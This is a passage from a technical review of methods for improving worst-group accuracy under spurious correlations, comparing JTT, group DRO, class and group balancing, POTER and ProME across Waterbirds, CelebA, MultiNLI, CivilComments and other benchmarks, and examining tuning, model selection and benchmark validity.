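A first model's errors include mislabeled examples as well as rare ones. If 10% of the Waterbirds labels were flipped at random, about 480 images would have the wrong label, and around 350 of them would be landbirds on land now labeled as waterbirds. A first model that relies on the background would classify most of these as landbirds, so they would enter the error set and appear 100 times each in the second run. They would far outnumber the 49 waterbirds on land.

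In *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that 10% label noise was enough to impair methods that focus on high-loss examples, on both Waterbirds and CelebA. They proposed selecting the examples on which the first model is most uncertain, whatever their label. They proved that, in a simple linear setting, high-loss examples are more likely than average to be mislabeled, but the most uncertain examples are not.

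More recent methods use the validation labels more directly. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) weight training images by similarity instead of by the first model's errors. Their method, POTER, uses the features of a pretrained network to compare each training image with rare-group validation images of the same class. Training images that resemble the rare ones get more weight. A landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" gets little, because it doesn't look like the waterbirds on land in the validation set. The weights stay fixed, and the classifier needs only one training run.

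POTER reached 90.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA. Its group weights on Waterbirds are close to JTT's, although it chooses them differently. Multiplying its average weights by the group sizes gives waterbirds on land about 12% of the total weight and landbirds on water 24%, compared with 16% and 23% for JTT. On CelebA, the blond class gets about 45% of the weight under POTER and 72% under JTT. This difference may be one reason POTER's average accuracy there was higher, at 91.2% compared with JTT's 88.0%.

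The methods differ more when some training labels are wrong. With 30% of them flipped, POTER still reached 85.3% on Waterbirds, while AFR, which refits the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples, fell from 88.3% to 52.9%. Jo and colleagues didn't test JTT with flipped labels. POTER depends on a validation set with correct class labels and examples from the rare groups.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports higher worst-group accuracy than JTT on Waterbirds (93.1%), CelebA (89.3%) and CivilComments (78.7%). The method first trains a network briefly and averages its features for each class. It then splits the training data in half, according to how much closer each example is to its own class's average than to the other's, and continues training with a penalty on differences in loss between the halves. Finally, it refits the last layer on validation data with group labels.

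The last step, the refit, seems to account for most of the improvement. On Waterbirds, Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the first stage, which differed in how they split the data and whether they used the penalty. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before the refit and from 90.3% to 91.6% after it, and the latter spread is no larger than the typical variation between runs. The version that split the data by loss, the signal most similar to JTT's, had the highest average both before and after.

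## Simple class balancing against the specialized methods

Part of JTT's benefit comes from giving more weight to the rarer class. An engineer can do that directly, without a first model or an error set. Idrissi and colleagues therefore compared JTT and group DRO with four simple balancing methods. Balancing the classes did slightly better than JTT on average. But well-tuned average-loss training also came within a point of JTT, so much of JTT's original lead seems to reflect a weak baseline.

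### Four kinds of balancing

Each of the four baselines balances classes or groups, either by discarding data (subsampling) or by changing how often training draws each example (reweighting).

| Baseline | Procedure | Group labels in training | CelebA images kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class subsampling | Discard random examples until every class is as small as the smallest | No | 48,534 |
| Class reweighting | Keep everything, but draw from each class equally often | No | 162,770 |
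| Group subsampling | Discard random examples until every group is as small as the smallest | Yes | 5,548 |
| Group reweighting | Keep everything, but draw from each group equally often | Yes | 162,770 |

Subsampling happens once, before training starts. Reweighting is the same procedure as the upsampling that LaBonte and colleagues describe.

Idrissi and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI and CivilComments. For each method and dataset, they drew 50 random combinations of learning rate, L2 penalty, batch size and, for JTT, T and λ. They ran every combination five times, for 7,000 training runs in all. They kept the combination and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so every method used group labels for tuning. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the five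 runs.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| JTT | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
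| Group reweighting | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets it averages 81.3%, the same as group reweighting and slightly less than group subsampling (82.2%).

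### How big a difference has to be

Idrissi and colleagues report that the balancing baselines match the specialized methods within error bars. For each dataset, they tested whether the methods with the same access to group labels could all have the same mean accuracy. The only exceptions were class subsampling, which did worse than the rest on CivilComments, and group DRO, which did better on MultiNLI. They treat the remaining methods as performing about equally.

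With five runs per method, though, this test can miss large differences. Class reweighting beat JTT by 7.3 points on CelebA, but JTT's results varied so much that the gap is only about two standard errors. That gap also accounts for nearly all of class reweighting's lead in the overall average.

The difference on CivilComments also looks real. Average-loss training scored about 6 points below both JTT and class reweighting, a gap of more than five standard errors. Toxic comments are only 11% of that dataset, so correcting the class balance should help most there.

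The MultiNLI results help gauge the noise. The classes are so close in size that class subsampling discards only 309 of 206,175 training pairs, which makes it almost the same procedure as average-loss training. Yet class subsampling scored 64.9% and average-loss training scored 67.6%. The difference probably comes from which 50 settings each method happened to draw. Even the five best settings for class subsampling ranged from 56.2% to 64.9%. A gap of two or three points on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that one method is better, even when it exceeds the standard deviations.

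### Average-loss training improved most

The rerun changed the result for average-loss training much more than for group DRO. The table compares the worst-group accuracies that Liu and colleagues reported with the new ones.

| Dataset | Average loss, earlier | Average loss, rerun | JTT, earlier | JTT, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 47.2% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 75.6% |
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 85.5% | 86.7% | 85.6% |
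| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 67.6% | 72.6% | 67.5% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 61.3% | 69.3% | 67.8% |

JTT's average lead over ordinary training fell from 16.2 points to 0.6. About 12 points of that change come from better results for average-loss training and 3 from worse results for JTT. (The CivilComments figures may not be comparable. Liu and colleagues scored the sixteen-group version, while LaBonte and colleagues list the rerun among the studies that used four groups.)

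Tuning is the most likely explanation. On CelebA, Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and L2 penalty, and chose 0.0001 for both when training on the average loss. Idrissi and colleagues' best model had the same learning rate and batch size but a penalty of 0.1, a thousand times stronger. Liu and colleagues had tried a penalty of 0.1 only with a learning rate of 0.00001.

The five best settings for average-loss training in the rerun scored between 75% and 81%, so the result did not depend on one lucky setting. All five used a penalty of 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.0001 or 0.001, so the earlier search could not have found any of them. The combination of penalty and learning rate seems to matter more than the penalty alone, since Sagawa and colleagues got only 37.8% in 2019 with a penalty of 0.1.

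The rerun may understate JTT's performance. Every method had the same budget of 50 settings, but JTT has two more hyperparameters. On CelebA, average-loss training had 105 possible combinations and JTT had 1,890, so the search could cover nearly half of the combinations for average-loss training but less than 3% of those for JTT. The search probably never tried the setting that gave Liu and colleagues 81.1%. Their result is also within two standard errors of the new one.

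Giving each method an equal tuning budget is still a reasonable way to compare them, because tuning also takes engineers time and compute in practice. But the rerun therefore measures how well each method does after a modest search, and JTT might improve with a longer one.

### What class weights do to a rare group

Class reweighting changes a group's weight according to how common its class is. If a group makes up a share s of the training data, its class makes up a share c, and there are K classes, the group's share of the weight becomes

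s / (K · c)

With two classes, a group therefore gains weight only if its class makes up less than half of the data.

| Dataset | Group | Share of its class in the data | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond men | 14.9% | 0.85% | 2.9% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 23.2% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 76.8% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| CivilComments | Toxic, identity mentioned | 11.3% | 6.6% | 29.1% |
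| CivilComments | Not toxic, identity mentioned | 88.7% | 33.6% | 18.9% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral, with negation | 33.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

An increase from 0.85% to 2.9% may seem too small to help blond men much. But the weights also make the model readier to answer "blond" for anyone. Suppose an unweighted model would give a photograph a probability p of showing a blond person. If each blond example counts γ times as much, the best prediction becomes

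γp / (γp + 1 − p)

which is above one-half whenever p is above 1/(1 + γ). On CelebA γ is 5.7, so the model answers "blond" once the original probability exceeds 15% instead of 50%. A blond man whom the unweighted model rated at 30% now gets the right label. This calculation assumes that the model can match the true probabilities, which a heavily regularized network can do only roughly.

Class reweighting does not remove the shortcut. In the CelebA training data, the odds of being blond are about 15 times as high for women as for men. Class reweighting multiplies both odds by 5.7, so their ratio stays at about 15 and gender remains just as informative about the label. Group reweighting makes the odds equal for women and men, which may be why the methods that balanced groups beat class reweighting on all four datasets, although only by 1 to 5 points.

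It also explains why class balancing does little on Waterbirds, where each class has its own rare group. In Liu and colleagues' results, training on average loss gave 72.6% accuracy on waterbirds on land and 73.3% on landbirds on water. Class weights make the model more likely to predict "waterbird", which helps the first group and hurts the second. Worst-group accuracy is the lower of the two, so it can hardly rise. If the only rare group were in the common class, class balancing would tend to lower that group's accuracy.

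A similar tradeoff can appear when the weights depend on groups. Ionescu and Hernandez (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated 3,000 datasets in which 7% to 14% of people had the event the model was meant to predict. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups' false negative rates, but partly by making the model miss more cases in the group where the event was more common. In a medical setting, that would mean more undetected illness in that group.

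### The two exceptions

On MultiNLI, group DRO beat group reweighting, the next best method, by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest balancing is too drastic for this dataset. Few pairs contain a negation word, so a model has to learn more than the shortcut anyway, and MultiNLI may not be a good test of methods against shortcuts. Group subsampling removes the correlation completely but leaves only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Group reweighting keeps all of them, but its best run stopped after two epochs. Group DRO can put a little more weight on the hard groups without discarding most of the data.

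A later experiment supports this account. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the size of the rare groups relative to the common ones while holding the amount of data constant. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Equal weights are a convenient default, but there is no general reason to expect them to be best for the worst group.

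The other exception is class subsampling on CivilComments, which scored 51.2%, 10 points below average-loss training. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that subsampling can discard most of an already small group. Here, that can only happen to groups of non-toxic comments, because the method keeps every toxic one. It removes 87% of the non-toxic comments, including most of those that mention a less common identity.

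However, class subsampling didn't collapse on this dataset when LaBonte and colleagues tried it with BERT. They used a much lower learning rate, 0.00001 rather than the 0.001 that Idrissi and colleagues selected for class subsampling in their search, so the failure may be due more to the tuning than to the method. Idrissi and colleagues advise against class subsampling in general, because it was also the weakest method on Waterbirds and MultiNLI.

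### Subsampling and reweighting in long training runs

Subsampling and reweighting give each group the same share of the training updates, but reweighting depends much more on regularization. Without strong regularization or early stopping, group reweighting lost an average of 12 points in Idrissi and colleagues' tests, class reweighting lost 6.5, and group subsampling lost 1.5. Group subsampling was also faster, taking about 5 minutes per epoch instead of 33.

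Idrissi and colleagues argue that reweighting resembles subsampling if training stops early, because the model has then trained on only part of the common groups. They estimate that a group-reweighted model on CelebA is trained on 44% of the majority examples in three epochs, but that figure appears to be for one epoch. If an epoch has as many draws as the dataset has images, the share is about 83% after three epochs and about 97% after six, when their best model stopped. The resemblance is closer on Waterbirds, where the best group-reweighted model stopped after three epochs. By then it had trained on about 64% of the landbirds on land at least once, and on each waterbird on land about 64 times.

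This repetition becomes a problem if training continues. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, a newer image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments. They used standard hyperparameters and trained until the models had nearly converged, which took about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA. On CelebA and CivilComments, class reweighting helped at first, but by the end of training it did no better than no balancing at all. The same happened when they multiplied the rare class's loss instead of drawing its examples more often.

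They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the rare group within the rare class. Over 20 epochs on CelebA, class reweighting presents each blond person about 67 times and each non-blond person about 12 times, so the network has many chances to memorize the 1,387 blond men. Early stopping seems to prevent the collapse, which would explain why Idrissi and colleagues got good results from the same method, since they used group labels to tune the stopping point.

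Class subsampling performed well on CelebA but reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, it shrinks the landbird class by a factor of 3.3, leaving only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. On CelebA, the only small group is in the rarer class, so subsampling keeps all of it.

LaBonte and colleagues then combined the two approaches by discarding part of the larger class and reweighting the rest. On CivilComments, for example, keeping three non-toxic comments for every toxic one preserves about 92,000 non-toxic comments, compared with 31,000 under full subsampling. Each toxic comment also appears less often than under plain reweighting. The combination did better than either method alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but subsampling was still best on CelebA.

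The choice of balancing method also affected whether larger models helped. Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that larger networks did worse on rare groups. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with between 3 million and about 100 million parameters, and found that worst-group accuracy generally rose with size when they used the right balancing method for the dataset. With no balancing or the wrong method, accuracy stayed flat or fell as size increased.

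Using group labels doesn't remove the risk of collapse. Hill and colleagues found that group reweighting, like class reweighting, broke down during long training on CelebA and CivilComments. Group subsampling remained stable, and on Waterbirds it avoided the damage that class subsampling does.

### Why discarding data can help

Results on Waterbirds show that extra data can hurt. After class subsampling, the training set has 2,226 images, including 56 waterbirds on land and about 56 landbirds on water. After group subsampling, it has 224 images, with 56 from each group. The sets differ in composition only in that the first has about 2,000 more images from the common groups, yet Idrissi and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% from the first and 89.1% from the second.

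Sagawa and colleagues' memorization account would explain this, since the additional ordinary photographs favor the shortcut. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers a geometric explanation for linear classifiers that fit all their training data. Such a classifier approaches the max-margin boundary, which depends only on the most extreme examples of each class, and a larger sample contains more extreme examples.

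Suppose that the inputs are single numbers. The common class has 10,000 examples centered on −3.5, the rare class has 100 centered on 3.5, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The max-margin boundary is halfway between the highest example of the common class and the lowest of the rare one. The highest of 10,000 normal draws is typically about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest of 100 is about 2.51 below it. This puts the boundary at

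[(−3.5 + 3.85) + (3.5 − 2.51)] / 2 = 0.67

which is closer to the rare class than to the common one. New examples from the rare class fall on the wrong side about 0.23% of the time. If the engineer discards all but 100 of the common examples, the expected boundary moves to 0 and this error rate drops to about 0.02%.

The effect depends on the tails of the distribution. If each class instead spreads evenly over a fixed interval, even a moderate sample nearly reaches the ends, and a larger one can't extend much further. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that in this case discarding data makes no difference in the limit. They prove similar results about the direction of the boundary for rare groups within balanced classes. When the tails are long enough, the common groups tilt the boundary toward the shortcut, and subsampling tilts it back.

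Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested the idea on real images by refitting the last layer of a trained network on group-balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were almost as large when the layer could use only four combined features, and on Waterbirds the leading feature did have tails. These results fit the theory but don't rule out the memorization account, which predicts the same improvement.

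A separate line of theory asks how much extra data from the common class could help at all. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) proves that, for the hardest problems in a certain family, no algorithm's excess error can be lower than

1 / (600 · m^(1/3))

where m is the number of examples from the rare class. The size of the common class doesn't appear in the bound. To halve it, an engineer would need eight times as many rare examples, and no number of common ones would do instead. Subsampling achieves the best possible rate in this worst case.

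Real problems may be easier than the worst case, and then discarding data hurts performance. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026) derives error guarantees for subsampling and for oversampling the rare class. The main term is larger for subsampling because it depends on the smaller number of examples that remain. In *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification*, Obuchi and Tanaka (2024) describe a simplified model in which leaving the data unbalanced gives the best features, whatever the loss. Their calculation relies on a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous.

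### Choosing a model without group labels

Idrissi and colleagues repeated the model selection using average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Selected by worst group | Selected by average | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| JTT | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
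| Class reweighting | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

Every method lost at least 10 points when tuned without group labels. Using group labels in training added only 7 points, measured as the gap between group DRO and average-loss training when both were tuned with group labels. An engineer who can label only the training set or the validation set is therefore better off labeling the validation set. Class reweighting with group labels only for validation reached 76.2%, while group subsampling with group labels only for training reached 68.4%.

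Average accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing a model because it favors models that neglect rare classes, and class labels allow a better one. LaBonte and colleagues chose among class-balancing methods and mixture ratios by accuracy on the worst class. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, this led to the same choices as worst-group accuracy, with test results of 81.1%, 74.1% and 77.6%. But they chose only how to balance the data, with the learning rate, penalty and number of epochs already fixed. Idrissi and colleagues had to choose those as well, and on CelebA the penalty and learning rate seem to have changed the result by more than 30 points.

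## Twenty methods on twelve datasets, and what the benchmarks can show

Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on four datasets, which is too few to tell whether simple balancing works well in general or only on those four. In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested 20 methods on 12 datasets. When no group labels were available, methods that balance the classes again beat CVaR and JTT on average, but one collection of chest X-rays accounted for more than half of the gain from class resampling. Researchers have since questioned whether some of these datasets measure what others use them to measure.

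### Earlier comparisons on unseen domains

Two earlier benchmarks found that few methods beat well-tuned average-loss training. They mostly concern domain generalization, in which a model is trained on data from several sources, or domains, and is then tested on a new one.

For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a test suite with nine methods and seven image datasets. Each dataset is divided into domains, which in one dataset are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They held out one domain at a time and trained on the rest, with 20 random hyperparameter settings per method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

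Average-loss training was 67.0% accurate on the unseen domains. The other eight methods ranged from 65.5% for group DRO to 67.2% for CORAL, which pushes the features to have the same means and covariances in every domain. About three-quarters of the gap between group DRO and average-loss training came from one dataset, DomainNet. Average-loss training also beat the best published result on all four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list one. They attribute this to a larger network, more varied image augmentation and careful tuning, and note that the competing methods might improve with the same changes.

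However, *ERM++* (2023) points out that this baseline oversamples the smaller domains so that all domains count equally, which plain average-loss training does not do. The comparison therefore shows that more elaborate uses of the domain labels added little beyond simple balancing.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters, since nobody has validation data from a domain they have never seen. They tested nine methods on colored digits, where color predicts the label but the relationship changes between domains. One of them, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for features for which the same classifier works best in every domain. IRM had an advantage only when they chose hyperparameters using validation data from the test domain. It then reached 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for average-loss training. With validation data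 from the training domains, all nine methods averaged about 52%.

*WILDS* extended the comparison to ten datasets with more realistic changes, such as new hospitals, new cameras and later years. Group DRO scored lower than average-loss training on nine of them. The exception was CivilComments, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. But class balancing alone reached 69.2%, so nearly all of the gain did not require knowing which identities a comment mentions.

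Koh and colleagues included only datasets where the change in data caused a large drop in performance. One dataset they left out shows that a model can do badly on a group for reasons that reweighting can't fix. Models were trained on records of New York police stops to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of having a weapon really had one. They did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops, and training only on the groups with the worst results didn't close the gap. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records for these groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

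### Four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues study groups that mostly do appear in the training data, but in different proportions from those that matter at test time. They describe an input x by its core features c, which really define the label y, and an attribute a, such as the background. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(y | x) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] · [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] · P(y)

The first factor is the part that a model should rely on. The second depends on how the attribute and label go together in the training data, and the third on how common each class is. If either of these changes after training, the model's probabilities will be wrong. This leads to four basic kinds of shift:

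| Kind of shift | In the training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute usually accompanies one label | Backgrounds in Waterbirds |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attribute values are rare | Negation words in MultiNLI |
| Class imbalance | Some classes are rare | Scans without disease in CheXpert |
| Unseen attributes | Some attribute values are missing | New backgrounds in ImageNetBG |

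Half of the 12 datasets combine several kinds of subgroup shift. Waterbirds, for instance, has the first three. Yang and colleagues measure spurious correlation with normalized mutual information, which is 0 when the attribute and label are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. Waterbirds, the dataset researchers use most often to illustrate shortcuts, is an extreme case. It scores 0.67, and no other dataset for which the team could compute the measure scores above 0.13.

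For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random hyperparameter settings and reran the best one with three random seeds. In total, they trained more than 10,000 models.

### Results without group labels

The main comparison uses no group labels, so both training and model selection use classes in place of groups. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, averaged over all 12 datasets and then for five of them.

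| Method | Average | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 59.9 | 69.1 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 41.7 |
| CVaR | 57.8 | 75.5 | 60.2 | 48.2 | 62.9 | 50.2 |
| JTT | 60.1 | 71.2 | 48.3 | 65.1 | 51.0 | 60.4 |
| Class resampling | 64.3 | 70.0 | 74.1 | 66.8 | 61.0 | 74.3 |
| Group DRO over classes | 64.5 | 73.1 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 61.5 | 74.7 |
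| Classifier retraining | 66.1 | 76.3 | 69.6 | 65.4 | 67.8 | 74.6 |

Class resampling, which Idrissi and colleagues call class reweighting, draws from each class equally often. Classifier retraining first trains a whole network on the average loss, then refits only its final classifier on class-balanced data.

In these results, group DRO ran without group labels. It gave more weight to whichever class had the higher loss, so it was an adaptive form of class balancing, and its average was almost the same as that of class resampling. It couldn't target blond men or neutral sentence pairs with a negation, because it had no information about gender or negation words. On MultiNLI, where the classes are equal in size, it scored 64.1%, slightly worse than average-loss training. When researchers later ran the same benchmark with group labels, group DRO scored 75.6% on MultiNLI.

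The gains were also uneven across datasets. Class resampling beat average-loss training by 4.4 points on average, but 61% of that lead came from CheXpert and another 31% from CelebA. On CheXpert, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 74.3%. On the other ten datasets, the average gain was only 0.4 points.

CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays, and the task is to tell whether a scan shows any abnormality. The groups combine this label with the patient's race and gender. Only about 10% of the scans belong to the smaller class, and race and gender are almost uncorrelated with the label. The model's main problem was therefore that it predicted the rare class too seldom, which class balancing corrects. The large gain is good evidence that balancing helps with rare classes but weak evidence about shortcuts.

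Without group labels, the tail objective CVaR scored 75.5% on Waterbirds, while class resampling scored 70.0%, barely above average-loss training. Class balancing helps one of the dataset's two rare groups at the other's expense, whereas CVaR can give more weight to both if their losses are high. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

CVaR's low overall average comes mostly from two datasets. It was 18 points worse than average-loss training on MultiNLI and 15 points worse on MIMICNotes, where the task is to predict patient deaths from clinical notes. On the other ten datasets it averaged 58.0%, slightly above the 57.2% for average-loss training. CVaR often helps a little but occasionally fails badly. An engineer without group labels might not notice the failure.

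The benchmark may underestimate some methods. The search ranges that Yang and colleagues list don't include the strength of the L2 penalty, which mattered a great deal in experiments by Sagawa and colleagues and by Idrissi and colleagues. JTT also had to spend at least 20% of its training steps on the first model. On CelebA that was at least two epochs, whereas Liu and colleagues stopped training it after one so that it wouldn't learn the exceptions. This could partly explain why JTT scored 9 points below average-loss training there.

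Results also depended on the kind of shift. Yang and colleagues tried balancing the data only while the network learned its features, or only while they fitted its final classifier. Balancing only for the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and 11.9 points on those with class imbalance, but did not change it on those with attribute imbalance. Balancing only for the features raised it by 1.1 points under attribute imbalance and slightly lowered it everywhere else. Neither helped with unseen attributes, as one would expect, since reweighting the training examples cannot add a background that none of them contains.

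### Choosing a model by its worst class

Yang and colleagues' most useful result for engineers is that choosing models by worst-class accuracy works much better than choosing them by average accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues had found that choosing by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by at least 10 points for every method. LaBonte and colleagues used worst-class accuracy to choose among balancing methods.

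To compare selection rules, Yang and colleagues recorded each model's performance throughout training and applied many rules for when to stop. They measured how far each choice fell short of an oracle that picks the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points.

| Selection rule | Six main datasets | All 12 datasets |
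|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Highest mean accuracy over classes | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 | 10.2 |

Selecting by overall accuracy was most harmful on CheXpert, where it led to a drop of 30.9 points. A model that always predicts the common class is about 90% accurate overall there, but its worst-class accuracy is zero.

The rule also worked when Yang and colleagues used it to choose hyperparameters. The final result was on average less than 2 points lower than when they chose by worst-group accuracy on labeled validation data.

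The rule works less well when the problem lies within a class, as on CelebA, where the loss was 5.0 points. The loss on Waterbirds was only 0.8 points, but its validation set is evenly split, so each rare group has half the weight in its class. This split provides information about groups even without group labels. The rule would probably do worse with an ordinary validation set, in which about 5% of waterbirds are on land.

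### Higher worst-group accuracy, lower precision

Across many models, Yang and colleagues found that those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

The worst-case figure is the lowest precision of any class. Worst-group accuracy instead measures the share of a group's examples that the model classifies correctly. Because each group contains examples of only one class, this measure doesn't directly penalize a model for predicting a rare class too often.

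Leaving aside the demographic groups, suppose 1,000 of 10,000 chest X-rays show no abnormality. Model A correctly classifies 40% of these normal scans and 98% of the abnormal ones. Model B correctly classifies 75% of each.

| | Lower of the two class accuracies | Normal scans called normal | Abnormal scans called normal | Precision for "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 400 | 180 | 69% |
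| Model B | 75% | 750 | 2,250 | 25% |

Model B has far higher worst-class accuracy, but three-quarters of the patients it labels healthy have something abnormal on their scans. Which model is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In this task, most hospitals would surely prefer Model A, since missing a disease is usually worse than taking a second look at a healthy patient.

The tradeoff partly depends on where the model draws the line between classes. Class balancing in effect lowers the threshold for predicting the rare class, so it also creates more false positives. A method that improved the features could raise both measures. Worst-group accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so Yang and colleagues recommend reporting other measures with it.

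### Whether the benchmarks measure the same thing

Averaging over 12 datasets makes sense only if they all measure something similar. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that they often don't. Methods' published scores on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with their scores on CelebA, and negatively with their scores on NICO++, a dataset of photographs of 60 kinds of objects in six settings, such as grass or dim light. The best method on Waterbirds, a form of last-layer retraining, was second worst on NICO++.

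Some of that disagreement may be noise. NICO++ has about 350 groups, with at most 50 test images each, and a method's score is its accuracy on the worst group. In Yang and colleagues' results without group labels, two methods scored exactly 33.3% in all three runs and another scored exactly 25.0%. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of images out of 50, so the worst group must be smaller than that. A few photographs may therefore determine the ranking.

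Bell and colleagues propose three tests that a benchmark for spurious correlations should pass:

- Average-loss training should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- Different methods should get different scores. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- The benchmark should rank methods in much the same way as other benchmarks with a similar problem, and less so as the problems differ. They call this convergent validity.

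Convergent validity requires a measure of how similar two problems are. Mutual information isn't enough, because it depends only on how often the attribute and label occur together. If someone replaced every background in Waterbirds with random noise, the labels for "land" and "water" would still correlate with the bird, but no model could use the correlation. Bell and colleagues therefore train two models, one on the average loss and one with group-balancing weights, and compare them on the worst test group:

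K = log [ P(correct labels | balanced model) / P(correct labels | average-loss model) ]

A high K means group balancing makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable, which suggests that the shortcut was a large part of the difficulty. A K near zero means balancing makes little difference. The published values are small enough that they are probably averages per example. If so, and if the logarithm is natural, the Waterbirds value of 1.32 means the balanced model typically gives the correct label about 3.7 times as much probability as the model trained without balancing.

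K behaved as expected when Bell and colleagues altered the data. It rose when they strengthened the correlation between background and bird or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Citybirds, their copy of Waterbirds with city and country backgrounds, had the same K as the original.

The test of convergent validity plots each benchmark's agreement with the others against the difference in K. The last column below shows how steeply agreement falls as that difference grows, so a higher number is better.

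| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

MultiNLI passes the tests for spread across groups and methods but fails the test for convergent validity. It is also the dataset on which group DRO clearly beat balancing in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, so group DRO's lead there may be real without being evidence that it is better at removing shortcuts. Bell and colleagues stress that they are criticizing this use of MultiNLI, not the dataset itself, which its creators built for another purpose.

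But the evidence against MultiNLI is weaker than it appears in the table, because K depends on the network. Bell and colleagues say that K values from ResNet-50 and BERT are not comparable, and they use BERT only for MultiNLI and CivilComments. Almost every comparison behind MultiNLI's low score is therefore with an image dataset. Because the values are not comparable, they also leave CivilComments out when they later match datasets by K.

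The tests also rely on group labels. ImageNetBG fails all three, but it has no labels for the backgrounds, so its "groups" are just its nine equal-sized classes. Balancing equal classes changes nothing, and K has to be close to zero whether or not the model uses the background. This version of the dataset therefore can't measure reliance on backgrounds, and failing the tests doesn't mean the shortcut is absent.

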